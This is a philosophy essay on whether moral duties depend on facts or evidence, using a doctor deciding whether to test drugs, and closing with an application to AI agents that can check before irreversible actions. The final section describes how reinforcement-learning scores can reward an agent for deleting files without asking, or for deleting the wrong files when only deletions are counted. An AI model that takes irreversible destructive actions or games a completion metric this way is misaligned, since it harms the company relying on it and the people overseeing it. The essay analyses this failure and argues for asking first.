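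In both exchanges, the better-informed speaker relies on the best information anyone present has. Björnsson and Finlay's simplest proposal fits this. When Jill states her conclusion in conversation, she presents the problem as shared, and her "ought" depends on everything the people in the conversation know between them. On this proposal, her claim was false when she made it because the colleague knew more, and he is right to say no.

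Advice can also come from someone who wasn't part of the conversation. In Kolodny and MacFarlane's version, the adviser is replaced by a physicist who lands in a helicopter and announces that the miners are in shaft A, so blocking A would save them. Perhaps the agent's claim was already about what he ought to do given all the information he would have by the time he had to act, including hers. Björnsson and Finlay think this is often what people mean, because otherwise deliberation would never lead anyone to look for more information. But it has the odd consequence that the agent's claim is false only because the physicist spoke.

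They conclude that people don't deliberate mainly to reach true beliefs about what they ought to do. The agent wants the miners to live. Suppose the physicist's data are complicated. If she shares them, he has a 99% chance of correctly concluding that he should block A, which saves ten, and a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that he should block neither, which saves nine. If she says nothing, he is certain to conclude that he should block neither, which is correct given his own information, and nine will live. Sharing the data makes him slightly more likely to answer his question wrongly, but she obviously should share them, because doing so raises the expected number of survivors from 9 to 9.99.

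This gives the prospectivist a good account of Jill's aim in testing. She wants John to be well, and her beliefs about her duty matter to her because they are her best guide to making him well. The test puts her in a better position to help him, whether or not it makes her more likely to be right about what she ought to do.

Björnsson and Finlay argue that the physicist can say "No" even if the agent's claim was true on his own information, because "yes" and "no" don't always apply to what the other person has just asserted. If one person says "I was told that Sally stole the money" and another answers "Yes, that's true, she did", the second person is confirming that Sally stole the money, not that the first person was told so. Likewise, once the physicist has landed, nobody cares what was best on the old information, and her "No" rejects what the agent was about to do. A pedant could still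 say, "Yes, that is what you ought to do, given what you know, but..."

This seems right about conversations in which someone is about to act. It is less convincing when the physicist watches over closed-circuit television, can't reach the agent, and mutters "No, he ought to block A" to herself. Björnsson and Finlay suggest that she is talking as if she were advising him. McKenna, in *Disagreeing about 'ought'*, accepts that they have explained how advice helps people deliberate, but not that they have explained reports of disagreement. Kolodny and MacFarlane propose that the two speakers disagree about a single claim, whose truth varies with the information of whoever assesses it. The exchange is still a test case for theories of words such as "ought", and *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) presents it again.

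### Judging Jill by tomorrow's evidence

Kiesewetter rejects the appeal to different senses of "ought", because it gives up the natural idea that an adviser tries to answer the question Jill is asking. He thinks prospectivists can keep a single "ought", because Jill is asking about something she will do later, and what she ought to do then depends on the evidence she will have then. By the time she prescribes, she will have heard her colleague, and her evidence will support B. So the colleague's remark is literally true when he makes it, and her earlier conclusion was false.

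The idea fits other things Jill might say. If she knows that somebody else in the room knows the cure, it would be odd for her to say that she ought to give A. She should say that she doesn't know yet what she ought to do. The idea also fits judgements about the past, since a prospectivist wouldn't assess Jill's prescription by evidence discovered years later.

Advice can therefore help make itself true, which Kiesewetter admits takes some getting used to. The truth of the colleague's remark also depends on whether it reaches her. If he is too far away for her to hear, she ought to give A, and Kiesewetter thinks the colleague should agree on reflection, however much he regrets it. If she hears him but distrusts him without good reason, his remark is still part of her evidence, and she ought to give B. If she has good reason to think he is lying, she ought to give A.

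On the prospective view, a colleague who deliberately keeps the cure to himself could truly tell her that she ought to give A. That sounds terrible, and Kiesewetter explains why by saying that the remark is true but misleading, because telling someone what she ought to do implies that the speaker is relying on the best information he could share. This is plausible, although the objectivist can explain it more simply by saying that the remark is false.

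Appealing to later evidence doesn't solve the problem about the test. Jill will have some evidence tomorrow whether she goes to the laboratory or stays at home, and on this account either body of evidence would settle what she ought to do.

### A duty that holds before and after the result

A prospectivist can reply that Jill has one duty throughout, which is to test and then give whichever drug the test supports. When the result arrives, she learns how to carry out this duty but doesn't acquire a new one, much as someone who has promised to catch the first train learns from a timetable when to be at the station.

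Since the test is perfect and B is the cure, it is already true before she tests that the result *would* point to B. If her duty were to give whichever drug the test would point to, she could fulfil it by guessing B without testing, and the prospective view would be the same as the objective one. The prospective view therefore has to say that her duty is to test, and to give a drug once the test *has* pointed to it.

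Kiesewetter develops a version of this proposal called dynamic perspectivism. On this view, as of tonight, Jill ought to do tomorrow whatever her evidence would support then if she sought evidence as she ought to in the meantime. He derives this from the idea of an optimal strategy, a course of action in which she always does what her evidence at that moment supports. Tonight she ought to plan to do tomorrow whatever every optimal strategy includes. Her present evidence supports testing tonight, and if she tests, her evidence tomorrow will support B. So it is already true tonight that she ought to give John B tomorrow, although she can't know it yet.

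On this account, what Jill says is literally true. B was the drug she ought to give all along, and she went to the laboratory to find that out, though it was never true that she ought to give it without testing. Lines 3, 4 and 5 of the objectivist's argument are then true, but line 6 doesn't follow, because her duty depended on the evidence she would have if she investigated as she should.

The account looks circular, since what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on what she ought to do to gather evidence before then. Kiesewetter answers that whether she ought to look for evidence now depends only on the evidence she has now, because she has no time to gather more before making that choice.

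He accepts that what Jill ought to do can change. If she doesn't go to the laboratory tonight and by morning it is too late to test, then she ought to give A. That seems right, because guessing would be reckless by then, and her fault is that she didn't test in time.

The objectivist can object that this makes Jill's duty depend on facts she is unaware of. Tonight she doesn't know that the result will favour B, yet that fact helps make it true that she ought to give B tomorrow. The objectivist can then ask why the simpler fact that B is the cure can't do the same. The prospectivist answers that Jill will learn the result if she does what her present evidence requires, so she never has to act on information she doesn't have.

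This account does better than the simpler ones, but it covers only what Jill learns by doing her duty. Suppose the delay would make John worse off by 15, so that she ought to give A without testing. She runs the test anyway out of curiosity, and it points to B. She would still say, "So I ought to give him B," just as she would if testing had been her duty. This time the account implies that the test changed her duty, because she would have given A if she had investigated only as much as she ought to. The conditional duty doesn't help either, since she never had a duty to test.

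### What the objectivist can still press

Unsought advice is a harder case. Suppose Jill has done all the research she should, nothing in it suggested asking anyone, and a stranger calls with the answer. Kiesewetter admits that sharing information here doesn't literally help Jill find out what she ought to do, since she could have answered that question just as correctly without it. He relies instead on Björnsson and Finlay's point that she cares about John's health and so wants to act on better information. He thinks this is a tolerable drawback of his view.

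According to the objectivist, Jill learns the same thing from the test, the telephone call or the result she should never have asked for, whether or not she was looking for it, or should have been. Explaining such similar remarks in the same way is a real advantage of objectivism. Graham can add that a conscientious person asks a single, unambiguous question about what it would be wrong to do, as Zimmerman and Kiesewetter also believe, and the stranger seems to have answered that question.

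The objectivist can also use the prospectivist's own account of why Jill tests. If she investigates because she wants what is actually best for John, it may seem arbitrary to deny that her duty is to do what is actually best. Kiesewetter replies by comparing action with belief. Suppose someone cares about the truth but knows only that a fair coin has landed. She ought not to believe that it landed heads, even if it did. Because she cares about the truth, she should wait until she has seen the coin. In the same way, Jill can want John to have the drug that cures him and be wrong to give it to him before she knows which one it is.

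The comparison shows that an aim and a duty can differ, which is all Kiesewetter needs to answer the charge of arbitrariness. It doesn't explain why Jill would tell the stranger that she had been wrong about what she ought to do, since a person who has just seen the coin land heads doesn't say that she ought to have believed it all along.

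## Evidence held, evidence obtainable and belief

The prospective view ties Jill's duty to her evidence. If she can order a laboratory test before prescribing, "her evidence" could mean what she knows now or what she could find out. The difference hardly matters when no test exists. When one does, whether the view can explain a duty to investigate depends on which sense is meant, and both seem to undermine the explanation.

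Suppose that Jill can run the perfect test until noon and has to prescribe at one o'clock. Running the test lowers the value of the outcome by 1. She skips it out of laziness, and at one o'clock she gives John the safe drug, A.

If Jill's duty depends on the **evidence held**, giving A is right, because A still has the highest expected value without the test result. A more diligent doctor would have had the result by then and would have been wrong to give anything but B. Jill has the easier duty because she knows less, so a doctor seems to benefit from avoiding evidence.

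If her duty depends on the **evidence obtainable**, she can't escape it by not testing. The test would point to B, so the obtainable evidence supports B even if she never runs it. But that evidence also supported B at eleven o'clock, when she was deciding whether to test.

| Option at eleven o'clock | Value on the evidence held | Value on the evidence obtainable |
|---|---|---|
| Test, then prescribe the cure | 99 | 99 |
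| A without testing | 90 | 90 |
| B without testing | 0 | 100 |
| C without testing | 0 | −100 |

A prospectivist who uses the last column has to conclude that Jill ought to hand over B without testing. That is the objectivist's verdict, and it leaves the duty to test unexplained.

If the obtainable evidence would be misleading, the obtainable-evidence view gives a worse verdict than the objective view. Suppose the test is right 99% of the time but would be wrong today. The obtainable evidence then favours C, the poison, so on this view Jill ought to give John C without testing, although nothing she knows yet favours it over B.

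An intermediate standard would use the evidence Jill would have if she had investigated as she should. At eleven o'clock she hasn't neglected anything, so the standard uses the evidence she holds, and she ought to test. By one o'clock she should have had the result, so she ought to give B. This keeps the duty to test and doesn't reward her for skipping the test. But at one o'clock Jill knows only that either B or C is the drug she ought to give, and that giving A is wrong. A conscientious person in that position would still give A, even if she regretted not having tested. So if Zimmerman's argument from conscientiousness defeats the objective view, it defeats this standard as well.

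### What Zimmerman means by available evidence

Zimmerman often writes of the evidence "available" to an agent, but he uses the word narrowly, to exclude evidence she would have to go and get. On Smith's reading of *Living with Uncertainty*, the relevant probabilities are the degrees of belief that the agent's evidence warrants, and only information immediately available to her counts. A review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is more explicit that Zimmerman counts only the evidence the agent actually has, not whatever she has access to or would have had if she had done her homework.

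Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, applies the prospective view to a promise. You lend him a book on Monday, and he promises to return it by Friday. His obligation is to do whatever is most likely to get the book back to you by then. Suppose he posts it, not having heard that the postal workers are on strike. If his duty depends on the evidence he holds, he has fulfilled it, although he could have learned of the strike from a newspaper. Whether he should have read one is a separate question that depends on what he already knew about the post.

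Smith's case of Harry made Zimmerman narrow his account further. In the reviewer's version, Harry's evidence yields a definite probability for every outcome, but he hasn't worked the probabilities out and has to decide now. If everything that follows from his evidence counts, he ought to prescribe one of the two risky treatments. Zimmerman concedes that a conscientious Harry would do nothing instead. In his 2014 book he therefore distinguishes the evidence a person has from the evidence she has availed herself of. The calculation uses only degrees of belief that she has formed and has justification for. Where she has none, some principle that doesn't use probabilities applies.

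This rescues the argument from conscientiousness but has a drawback. Jill could change her duty on the earlier version by not collecting evidence, and on the later one she can also change it by not thinking. The reviewer imagines an urgent choice between two acts with the same possible benefit, one of which could be disastrous while the other is at worst neutral. You conclude that you ought to do the safer one. Then you have a moment to reflect on the evidence you already had, and you see that the riskier act is more likely to bring the benefit and very unlikely to end in disaster. Zimmerman has to say that your first conclusion was correct and that your duty changed when you reflected, though it would be natural to say that the first conclusion was a mistake.

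Other people's claims on you can also vanish. If you borrow a book, promise to return it and then forget all about it, you may have no beliefs left that favour returning it. The reviewer points out that you may then have no obligation to return it and, since Zimmerman thinks that rights and obligations correspond, the owner may have no right to get it back. Zimmerman faces a similar difficulty over a jury that convicts a defendant who has proved his innocence, because unconscious racial bias has distorted its view of the evidence. On his view, whether the jury violated the defendant's rights depends on what the jurors' remaining beliefs would have favoured without the biased ones, which is obscure. The answer would be clear if the jury's duty depended on its total evidence.

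These are serious objections to the narrower standard. A prospectivist could go back to total evidence, but Harry's case would then be a problem again for anyone who relies on the argument from conscientiousness. Mason doesn't rely on it, so she has less reason to follow Zimmerman in adopting the narrower standard.

Littlejohn, writing about the earlier book, complained that Zimmerman didn't make it entirely clear what a person's evidence consists of. His example was the doctor whose professor will identify the cure if she gets a probability question right. Her evidence may include some information about how likely she is to get such questions right, but many people have little such information, only a feeling of confidence. If that feeling counts as evidence, Zimmerman's view implies that an overconfident doctor ought to trust an answer she shouldn't, and that a timid one ought to distrust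 an answer she should rely on.

The same problem affects the duty to check. A doctor who is sure of her arithmetic has no reason to go over it, though she may be the doctor who most needs to. Requiring confidence to be justified deals with the plainly arrogant doctor, but it helps less with a doctor whose arithmetic has never been checked, since there may be no particular degree of confidence that is justified for her.

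Zimmerman also counts evidence about what is valuable. The reviewer illustrates this with another version of Jill's choice. She can relieve her patient's condition with no moral drawback, or cure it with either of two drugs. To prepare one she must kill a dog, and to prepare the other she must destroy the last members of an unremarkable species of lichen. A trusted adviser tells her that one of these acts would sacrifice something of immense importance, but doesn't say which. A conscientious Jill would settle for relieving the condition. If she could find out more about the value of lichen, it seems she could have a duty to do so, just as she has a duty to test the drugs.

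Littlejohn is uneasy about treating ignorance of facts and ignorance of values alike. He imagines a father choosing between two vaccines that protect equally well against cervical cancer. One also protects against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, and the father rejects it because he wants the risk of infection to deter his daughter from premarital sex. Littlejohn doesn't know how to describe the father's evidence about values, but he knows that the man fails in his duty as a father. If a bad enough moral outlook can count as part of the evidence, it can distort a person's duties and remove any reason to reconsider them.

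### Skipping the test as an earlier wrong

A prospectivist who uses the evidence held can say that Jill ought to give A once it is too late to test, and that her fault was not testing in time. At eleven o'clock, testing had the highest expected value on the evidence she already held, so she can be faulted without appeal to evidence she had yet to obtain.

It also removes the impression that an agent benefits from staying ignorant. A doctor who tests and then gives B does nothing wrong. A doctor who skips the test and gives A commits one wrong, with an expected loss of 9. If she skips the test and guesses, she commits a second wrong, because guessing at one o'clock has an expected value 90 lower than giving A.

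The Notre Dame reviewer allows that Zimmerman can require people to gather evidence, so he doesn't accuse Zimmerman of encouraging laziness. He objects that Jill could learn her present obligations without a test. Björnsson and Finlay's point that she cares about John's health answers this objection.

Nor can Jill use her own future negligence as an excuse. *What kind of perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter 2018) gives a parallel. On Monday, someone promises to help a friend on Friday. On Tuesday she considers leaving on a trip that would make this impossible, and she knows that she is weak and will go. By Friday she will be unable to help, so she will have no obligation to help *then*, since nobody ought to do what she can't. If only her obligations on Friday mattered, she could conclude on Tuesday that the promise was no obstacle to the trip, but that conclusion is clearly wrong. Her deliberation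 on Tuesday concerns what she ought, as of Tuesday, to do on Friday. Likewise, a lazy Jill may know at eleven that giving A will be right at one o'clock, but this doesn't permit her to skip the test.

Kiesewetter mainly criticises Zimmerman for using the wrong evidence to determine duties to act later. They agree that what Jill ought to do immediately depends on the evidence she has now, but Zimmerman applies the same limit to what she ought now to do later. Kiesewetter knows of no argument for doing so, and thinks people are tempted to generalise from the immediate case without noticing that they need one. His own rule develops the dynamic perspectivism already described, so it counts the evidence Jill would have at one o'clock if she tested as she ought to.

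The best answer to the dilemma is that the evidence Jill holds determines whether she ought to test. The evidence she could obtain bears on what she ought to prescribe later, but only because she ought to obtain it.

The rule also has to exclude evidence that Jill could have only if somebody else behaved better. In his 2014 book, Zimmerman considers what she is asking when she consults Jack, a colleague who knows which drug is the cure. He takes her to be asking what she would be obliged to do later if *we*, meaning Jack and herself, did what we ought to do in the meantime. Kiesewetter imagines that Jack refuses to share what he knows. If Jack did as he ought, Jill would learn which of B and C to give, so on Zimmerman's reading she already knows that A is the wrong answer to her question. Yet a conscientious Jill would give A, so Zimmerman's own argument from conscientiousness counts against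 his reading. Kiesewetter's solution is to replace "we" with "I", so that information Jack could easily give, but won't, has no bearing on Jill's duty.

To judge whether Jill ought to test, we also have to settle what she would do afterwards. Suppose she would run the test, lose the result and give A anyway, a sequence worth 89. An actualist who accepts the prospective view will say she would do better to give A at once. Zimmerman, as a possibilist, thinks she ought to test, because she could avoid losing the result.

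Littlejohn gives a case that raises a problem for combining possibilism with the prospective view. A patient can get a complete cure worth 36 in one town, or a partial cure in another, worth 8 by the southern road and 6 by the northern one. Only the northern road leads to the complete cure, but it also leads to a town where patients die. Everyone who has gone north has forgotten which town is which and settled for the partial cure, worth 6. Half of the experts think travellers forget through moral weakness they could have resisted, and the other half think somebody tampers with their minds. If weakness is the explanation, a traveller *could* reach the complete cure. Zimmerman's view therefore seems to value the northern road at 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 6 = 21, against 8 for the southern one.

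Littlejohn thinks that you should clearly go south, and it's hard to disagree, since everyone who has gone north has ended up with 6. His travellers lose evidence they started with, whereas a careless Jill would lose evidence she had just collected. But in both cases it seems wrong to ignore what will probably happen. A test result that Jill is sure to mislay won't help John.

An earlier wrong also requires an earlier moment when the agent's evidence favoured investigating. If Jill has never heard of the test and has no reason to suspect that one exists, she does nothing wrong at any point. If she skipped a staff meeting because she expected to hear about new tests there, skipping it may have been wrong.

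### When ignorance is the agent's own fault

Zimmerman traces blame back in a similar way. We normally excuse people for what they couldn't have known, but not for what they should have found out. Pongiglione notes in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* (2021) that a driver should make sure nobody is standing behind her car before she backs up to park. Gideon Rosen calls the requirement to take such steps a "procedural epistemic obligation". Pongiglione derives these obligations from others, such as the obligation not to harm people.

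According to Littlejohn, Zimmerman thinks a person is to blame for a wrong act only if she believed it was wrong, or if her failure to believe this resulted from something else she did while believing it was wrong. On this account, Jill is to blame for skipping the test if she thought she ought to run it. If she sincerely thought tests were a waste of time, and hadn't knowingly done wrong in forming that opinion, she is not to blame.

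Littlejohn finds this hard to accept because it implies that someone who believes he owes nearly everything to the poor, but occasionally buys an ice cream, is more to blame than a murderous tyrant who has never considered that mass killing might be wrong. Zimmerman can call the tyrant reprehensible, but Littlejohn doesn't see what that means if the tyrant isn't responsible for what he did.

In *Ethics of ignorance*, Wieland (2020) distinguishes two views of when people are culpable for not having informed themselves. According to volitionism, they are culpable only if they were aware that they had to. According to attributionism, it is enough that their ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern. If Jill never thinks of testing because she doesn't care what happens to John, she is blameless on the volitionist view and culpable on the attributionist one. The attributionist verdict seems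 closer to how patients would judge her. But both views assume that she should have informed herself, so they can't settle which evidence gave her that duty.

### Whether beliefs can require an investigation

On the subjective view, Jill's evidence matters only through her beliefs. Zimmerman notes that Ross distinguished two versions of this view. On the first, the right act is one that would suit the agent's situation if it were as she thinks it is. On the second, which Ross accepted, the right act is one that she *thinks* suits her situation. On Ross's version, a doctor has no duty to test if it hasn't occurred to her that testing would be suitable. On the first version, she could have the duty without having drawn that conclusion, provided she knew about the test and knew that she couldn't tell the drugs apart.

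Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that a deontological theory can't properly require anyone to gather information if it makes duties depend on the agent's beliefs, as Prichard's and Ross's theories do. Deontological theories recognise duties such as keeping promises and treating people justly, and don't reduce them to producing good results.

Such a theory might simply add a free-standing duty to investigate. In *Duty and Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach quotes Smith's objections that such duties give poor advice, give too little detail, or have no rationale. Nobody should question all her beliefs before acting, and a duty to inquire "to a reasonable degree" doesn't specify when to stop. Some duties to check do look free-standing. Kiesewetter mentions a journalist who has to double-check a true story before publishing it, though she wouldn't have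 to if she knew for certain that it was true. But the obvious purpose of her duty is to avoid publishing falsehoods.

So Smith turns to a derivative duty to gather information. She adapts the objective principle discussed earlier, so that the duty depends on whether the agent *believes* that gathering information would lead her to produce the most deontic value. Smith's test case is Claire, the manager whose moral code tells her to lay off the less productive of two employees, Max and Mina. If Claire has no belief about which one that is, the code tells her to lay off Max, the more recent hire. Claire correctly believes that if she investigated, she would form an accurate belief about their productivity and then do whatever her code required.

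Claire clearly ought to investigate. The theory would imply this if laying off the less productive employee after investigating had a deontic value of, say, 12, and laying off Max without investigating had a value of 11. Smith argues that the theory cannot justify these values. On a belief-based theory, unlike an objective one, Claire has no duty to lay off the less productive employee until she has a belief about who that is, so investigating would create the duty. If she doesn't investigate, she will have a less weighty duty to lay off Max, and she will fulfil it. The theory can require her to investigate only with the principle that people ought to create weightier duties for themselves so that they can fulfil them.

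Smith argues against that principle with the case of Devon. Kate asks Devon to look after her cat while she is on holiday, and Fred asks him to look after his goldfish. Kate and Fred can each find an equally good sitter if Devon declines, but if he promises, nobody else will feed the animal. Breaking the promise about the cat would be worse than breaking the one about the fish, so promising Kate would create a weightier duty. Yet that gives Devon no reason to promise Kate rather than Fred. Lee-Stronach adds on Smith's behalf that if it did, we might even have to damage people's property to acquire a weighty duty to compensate them.

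Smith concludes that breaking a promise has negative value, while keeping one adds no value to the act. She thinks this is true of every created duty. Claire would therefore score 0 whether she investigated and laid off the less productive employee or didn't investigate and laid off Max. Neither course is better, so she has no duty to investigate.

Smith is convincing about promises, but it is less clear that Claire is in Devon's position. Somebody will feed the cat and the fish whichever promise Devon makes, whereas the wrong person may lose a job because of Claire's ignorance.

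### Swenson's ideals

Swenson defends belief-based theories by denying that the two cases are alike. He imagines two business owners who have a duty to pay a living wage if they can, and otherwise to pay as close to one as possible. One pays a living wage, and the other, who can't, pays as much as she can. Neither does anything wrong, but there is something regrettable about what the second owner pays. Swenson infers that a duty comes with both an ideal and a rule for approximating it when the agent can't achieve it. Other things being equal, an act has more deontic value the closer it comes to the ideal.

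In a belief-based theory, the ideal for layoffs is to lay off the person you believe to be least productive. Claire achieves this if she investigates but misses it if she follows the fallback rule instead, so it is correct to rank 12 above 11. The ideal for promises is to keep every promise you have made. Devon achieves this completely with either the cat or the fish, and would also achieve it by promising nothing. Swenson can even grant that fulfilling a created duty never has positive value. He could assign 0 to acts that achieve the ideal and, say, −5 to acts that fulfil a duty but fall short of the ideal.

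He then considers a harder case, in which the ideal an agent achieves depends on whether she investigates. Daisy's daughter is seriously ill, and Daisy doesn't know which clinic is best. She believes that if she finds out, the best clinic will turn out to be a distant one, and that taking her daughter there will mean breaking a promise to give a lecture. If she doesn't find out, she may use the local clinic and can keep her promise. Swenson thinks she ought to find out, because the ideal for parents matters more here than the ideal for promises.

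He expects that defenders of belief-based theories will always find a suitable principle. They can argue that whenever someone ought to investigate, failing to do so is regrettable, which shows that she missed some ideal. But this reasoning infers the values from the duty to investigate, so it shows that a belief-based theory can accommodate the duty, but not why the duty exists. Swenson accepts something like this, since he allows that ideals may reveal deontic values without explaining them.

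Lee-Stronach has more specific objections. Coming closer to an ideal isn't always better. If Claire could investigate only by invading the employees' privacy, she might come closer to laying off the right person and still treat them less justly. Regret isn't a reliable measure either. Suppose there is a third employee, Manuel, and productivity counts against him, having the fewest dependants counts against Mina, and fairness counts against Max. Claire will have something to regret whichever of them she lays off, so regret doesn't rank her options. Swenson's principles also don't determine whether Claire should investigate when the investigation might mislead her.

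### Lee-Stronach's decision tree

Lee-Stronach presents his solution in *The Problem of Ignorance* (*Ethics*, 2020). He thinks that Smith goes wrong by considering only what Claire believes outright. Smith deliberately sets aside people who are merely uncertain and concentrates on those with false beliefs or none. But somebody with no belief about which of two employees is less productive can still be about equally confident in each possibility. Because Claire has so little evidence, Lee-Stronach gives her a range of probabilities that Max is less productive, from 0.4 to 0.6, instead of an exact figure.

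Laying off the less productive employee has a value of 0, and laying off the other has a value of −1. Lee-Stronach treats laying off Max by mistake as slightly less bad, because he joined more recently, but the difference is too small to matter here. An investigation would be 99% accurate. The tree has one branch for not investigating and two for the possible findings.

| Branch | Probability that Max is less productive | Expected value of laying off Max | Expected value of laying off Mina |
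|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | About 0.5 | About −0.5 | About −0.5 |
| Finding: Max is less productive | About 0.99 | About −0.01 | About −0.99 |
| Finding: Mina is less productive | About 0.01 | About −0.99 | About −0.01 |

If Claire doesn't investigate, her best choice is worth about −0.5. If she does, she will lay off whoever the investigation identifies, with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, so her best choice is worth about −0.01 whatever the finding. The value of information is therefore about 0.49. The vagueness of her initial probability makes no difference, since the value without investigating is always between −0.6 and −0.4, which is worse than −0.01. Lee-Stronach's rule is that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has definitely better prospects. Under this rule, Claire has to investigate, even though she doesn't believe outright that doing so will produce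 the most value.

The tree can also represent the uncertainty that Swenson's principles leave out. If the investigation were only 60% accurate and Claire's initial probability were 0.5, investigating would raise the expected value from −0.5 to −0.4, and she could weigh that gain against the time it would take.

Lee-Stronach says he is granting Smith's claim about created duties for the sake of argument, but it isn't clear that he does. On the code Smith gives Claire, a manager with no belief about productivity fulfils her duty by laying off Max, and by Smith's rule she scores 0 even if Mina was in fact less productive. In the tree, she scores nearly −1 in that case. The tree therefore measures whether Claire laid off the right person, which doesn't depend on her beliefs. Her beliefs supply only the probabilities. This measure is probably an improvement, but a belief-based theory that adopts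 it has changed its account of what matters morally.

Some deontologists also doubt that duties have values that can be multiplied by probabilities. Lee-Stronach answers that decision theory has many versions, including some that allow for risk aversion or incomparable values, and that critics would have to show that none of them suits deontology. He admits that nobody has yet worked out a complete deontological decision theory.

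False beliefs are a harder problem for Lee-Stronach's approach. He says that it covers them too, and it does if the agent has enough doubt. Suppose that Claire is 90% confident, wrongly, that Mina is less productive. By her own estimate, laying Mina off at once has an expected value of −0.1, and investigating first raises this to −0.01. But if she is 99% confident, a finding against Max would only bring her to even odds, so investigating has no expected benefit. If she is more confident than that, she will lay off Mina whatever she finds. On this approach, then, Claire has no duty to investigate if her prejudice is strong enough.

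On the prospective view, what Claire ought to do depends on how confident her evidence entitles her to be, so her unfounded certainty doesn't excuse her. This is a stronger reason to prefer evidence to belief than any in Smith's argument about created duties.

### Counting results instead of duties

Smith's argument has little force against consequentialists, including those who tie duties to beliefs. On the prospective view, the test does create Jill's duty to give B, so Smith's question about Claire applies to Jill too, and one can ask why she should create the duty. A consequentialist can answer that John will be cured. The cure is worth 100 whether or not anyone had a duty to provide it, and fulfilling the duty adds no further value.

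The same answer explains why Devon may promise whichever friend he likes. The cat and the fish will be equally well cared for either way, so neither promise has better results. In Claire's case the results do differ, if the consequentialist counts a just layoff as better than an unjust one. Smith's puzzle would return only for a consequentialist who thought that fulfilled duties were good in themselves. That consequentialist would have to explain why people shouldn't take on duties just to fulfil them.

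This also means that a consequentialist shouldn't see Jill's duty at one o'clock as an advantage she gained by skipping the test. Her duty is easier to fulfil than the diligent doctor's, but what matters is John's health, not the number of duties fulfilled. On the evidence Jill held at eleven o'clock, she could expect her laziness to leave him 9 worse off.

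## What each view tells an AI system that could check before acting

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by sending commands to other software, and some of those commands have irreversible effects. Before sending one, the agent can often ask the person who set the task or look something up. Its choice is then like Jill's, because a guess will probably turn out well and checking will make the result slightly worse if the guess would have been right.

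Suppose a company tells an agent to delete its old customer records. The agent finds some files that, on its evidence, have a 97% chance of being the right ones. If they aren't, the company still needs them and has no copy. Deleting the right files is worth 10, deleting the wrong ones is worth −1,000, and leaving the files alone is worth 0. An employee knows which files the company needs, but asking her takes up her time, which lowers the value of the outcome by 1.

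| Option | Value if the files are the right ones | Value if they are the wrong ones | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −1,000 | −20.3 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 9 | −1 | 8.7 |
| Leave the files alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the prospective view, the agent ought to ask, and it would need to be at least 99.9% sure that it had the right files before it could delete them without asking. If *p* is the chance that the files are the wrong ones, deleting them has an expected value of 10 − 1,010*p* and asking has an expected value of 9 − 10*p*, so asking is better whenever *p* is more than 0.1%.

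On the objective view, what the agent should do depends on which files it has found. In 97 cases out of 100 they are the right ones, and asking first is a mistake, because it is worth 9 and deleting them at once is worth 10. In the other three cases, asking is worth 999 more than deleting but 1 less than leaving the files alone. Asking is therefore never the objectively best act, and the agent could work this out in advance, as Jill could with her test.

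*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019), a paper on machine ethics, describes a formal logic that separates objective from subjective obligations, for situations in which it matters what an agent knows. Someone who accepts both kinds of obligation could use this logic to say that the agent objectively ought to delete the files and subjectively ought to ask. But the agent can send only one command, so its designer still has to choose which obligation it should act on.

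An objectivist designer could still program the agent to follow the subjective rule, treating expected value as a decision procedure, and the agent would then ask before acting. The two views can therefore lead to the same program if someone writes the agent's rules by hand. The difference matters more when the agent learns from scores that someone gives its results.

### Scoring one deletion and scoring many

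Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the scores measure what actually happened, they rank the system's acts as an objectivist would. When the files are the right ones to delete, a system that deletes them at once scores 10 and one that asks first scores 9, so training on that case alone would favour guessing.

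Over 100 cases, an agent that always deletes scores 97 × 10 − 3 × 1,000 = −2,030, while an agent that always asks scores 97 × 9 − 3 × 1 = 870. Asking is better by an average of 29 per case, so training on all 100 favours it. The average of many actual results comes close to the expected value, so nobody has to build expected value into the scores and the agent doesn't have to calculate it. Training on objective scores can thus teach a policy that a prospectivist would recommend.

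The objectively best policy would be to delete the files without asking in the 97 cases and leave them alone in the other three, for a total of 970. But training can't teach this if the cases look the same to the agent, because any rule it learns will then treat them alike. The agent can learn only to delete, to ask, to leave the files alone, or to choose randomly among these. Of these policies, asking has by far the highest expected total. Always deleting would do better than always asking over 100 cases only if none involved the wrong files, which has a probability of about 5%. An objectivist who judged policies by their actual totals would therefore nearly always agree with the prospectivist about which one to teach.

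Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism*, an online essay, makes a similar argument for judging even single decisions by expected value. In its example, Bob picks the option with the higher expected value and gets a worse result than the alternative would have given him. According to the essay, we should still say that he decided well, because we evaluate decisions to affect future ones, and we'd want him to choose the same way again. This assumes that his probabilities were fairly accurate. If they weren't, the bad result may be a sign that he should revise them. An objectivist could reply that a judgement can be useful without being true, but a developer training an agent needs only a useful one.

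Training on results won't teach the agent to ask unless the training cases and the scores represent disasters properly. The table below gives the totals for 100 cases under different arrangements.

| How the developer trains the agent | Always delete | Always ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scores show the full value of each result | −2,030 | 870 |
| No case involves the wrong files | 1,000 | 900 |
| A wrong deletion scores −10 | 940 | 870 |
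| 1 point for each correct deletion | 97 | 97 |
| 1 point for each correct deletion, and nobody answers questions | 97 | 0 |
| 1 point for each deletion, correct or not | 100 | 97 |

The result in the second row could easily happen by chance. If only one case in 500 involved the wrong files, asking would still be slightly better on average, but a run of 100 cases would contain no wrong files about 82% of the time. Deleting would then score higher in every case the agent met. The third row shows that the size of the penalty matters as well as its sign. Deleting scores better than asking unless the penalty for a wrong deletion is more than about 33.

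An agent scored only on completed tasks has at best no reason to ask, since a correct deletion earns 1 point whether or not a question came first. Any small penalty for taking longer would then favour guessing. If nobody answers questions during training, asking earns nothing. A developer who checks only that the agent deleted something will reward it for deleting the wrong files. The agent can also be rewarded for this mistake by accident, if the company doesn't notice the loss until months after the agent is scored.

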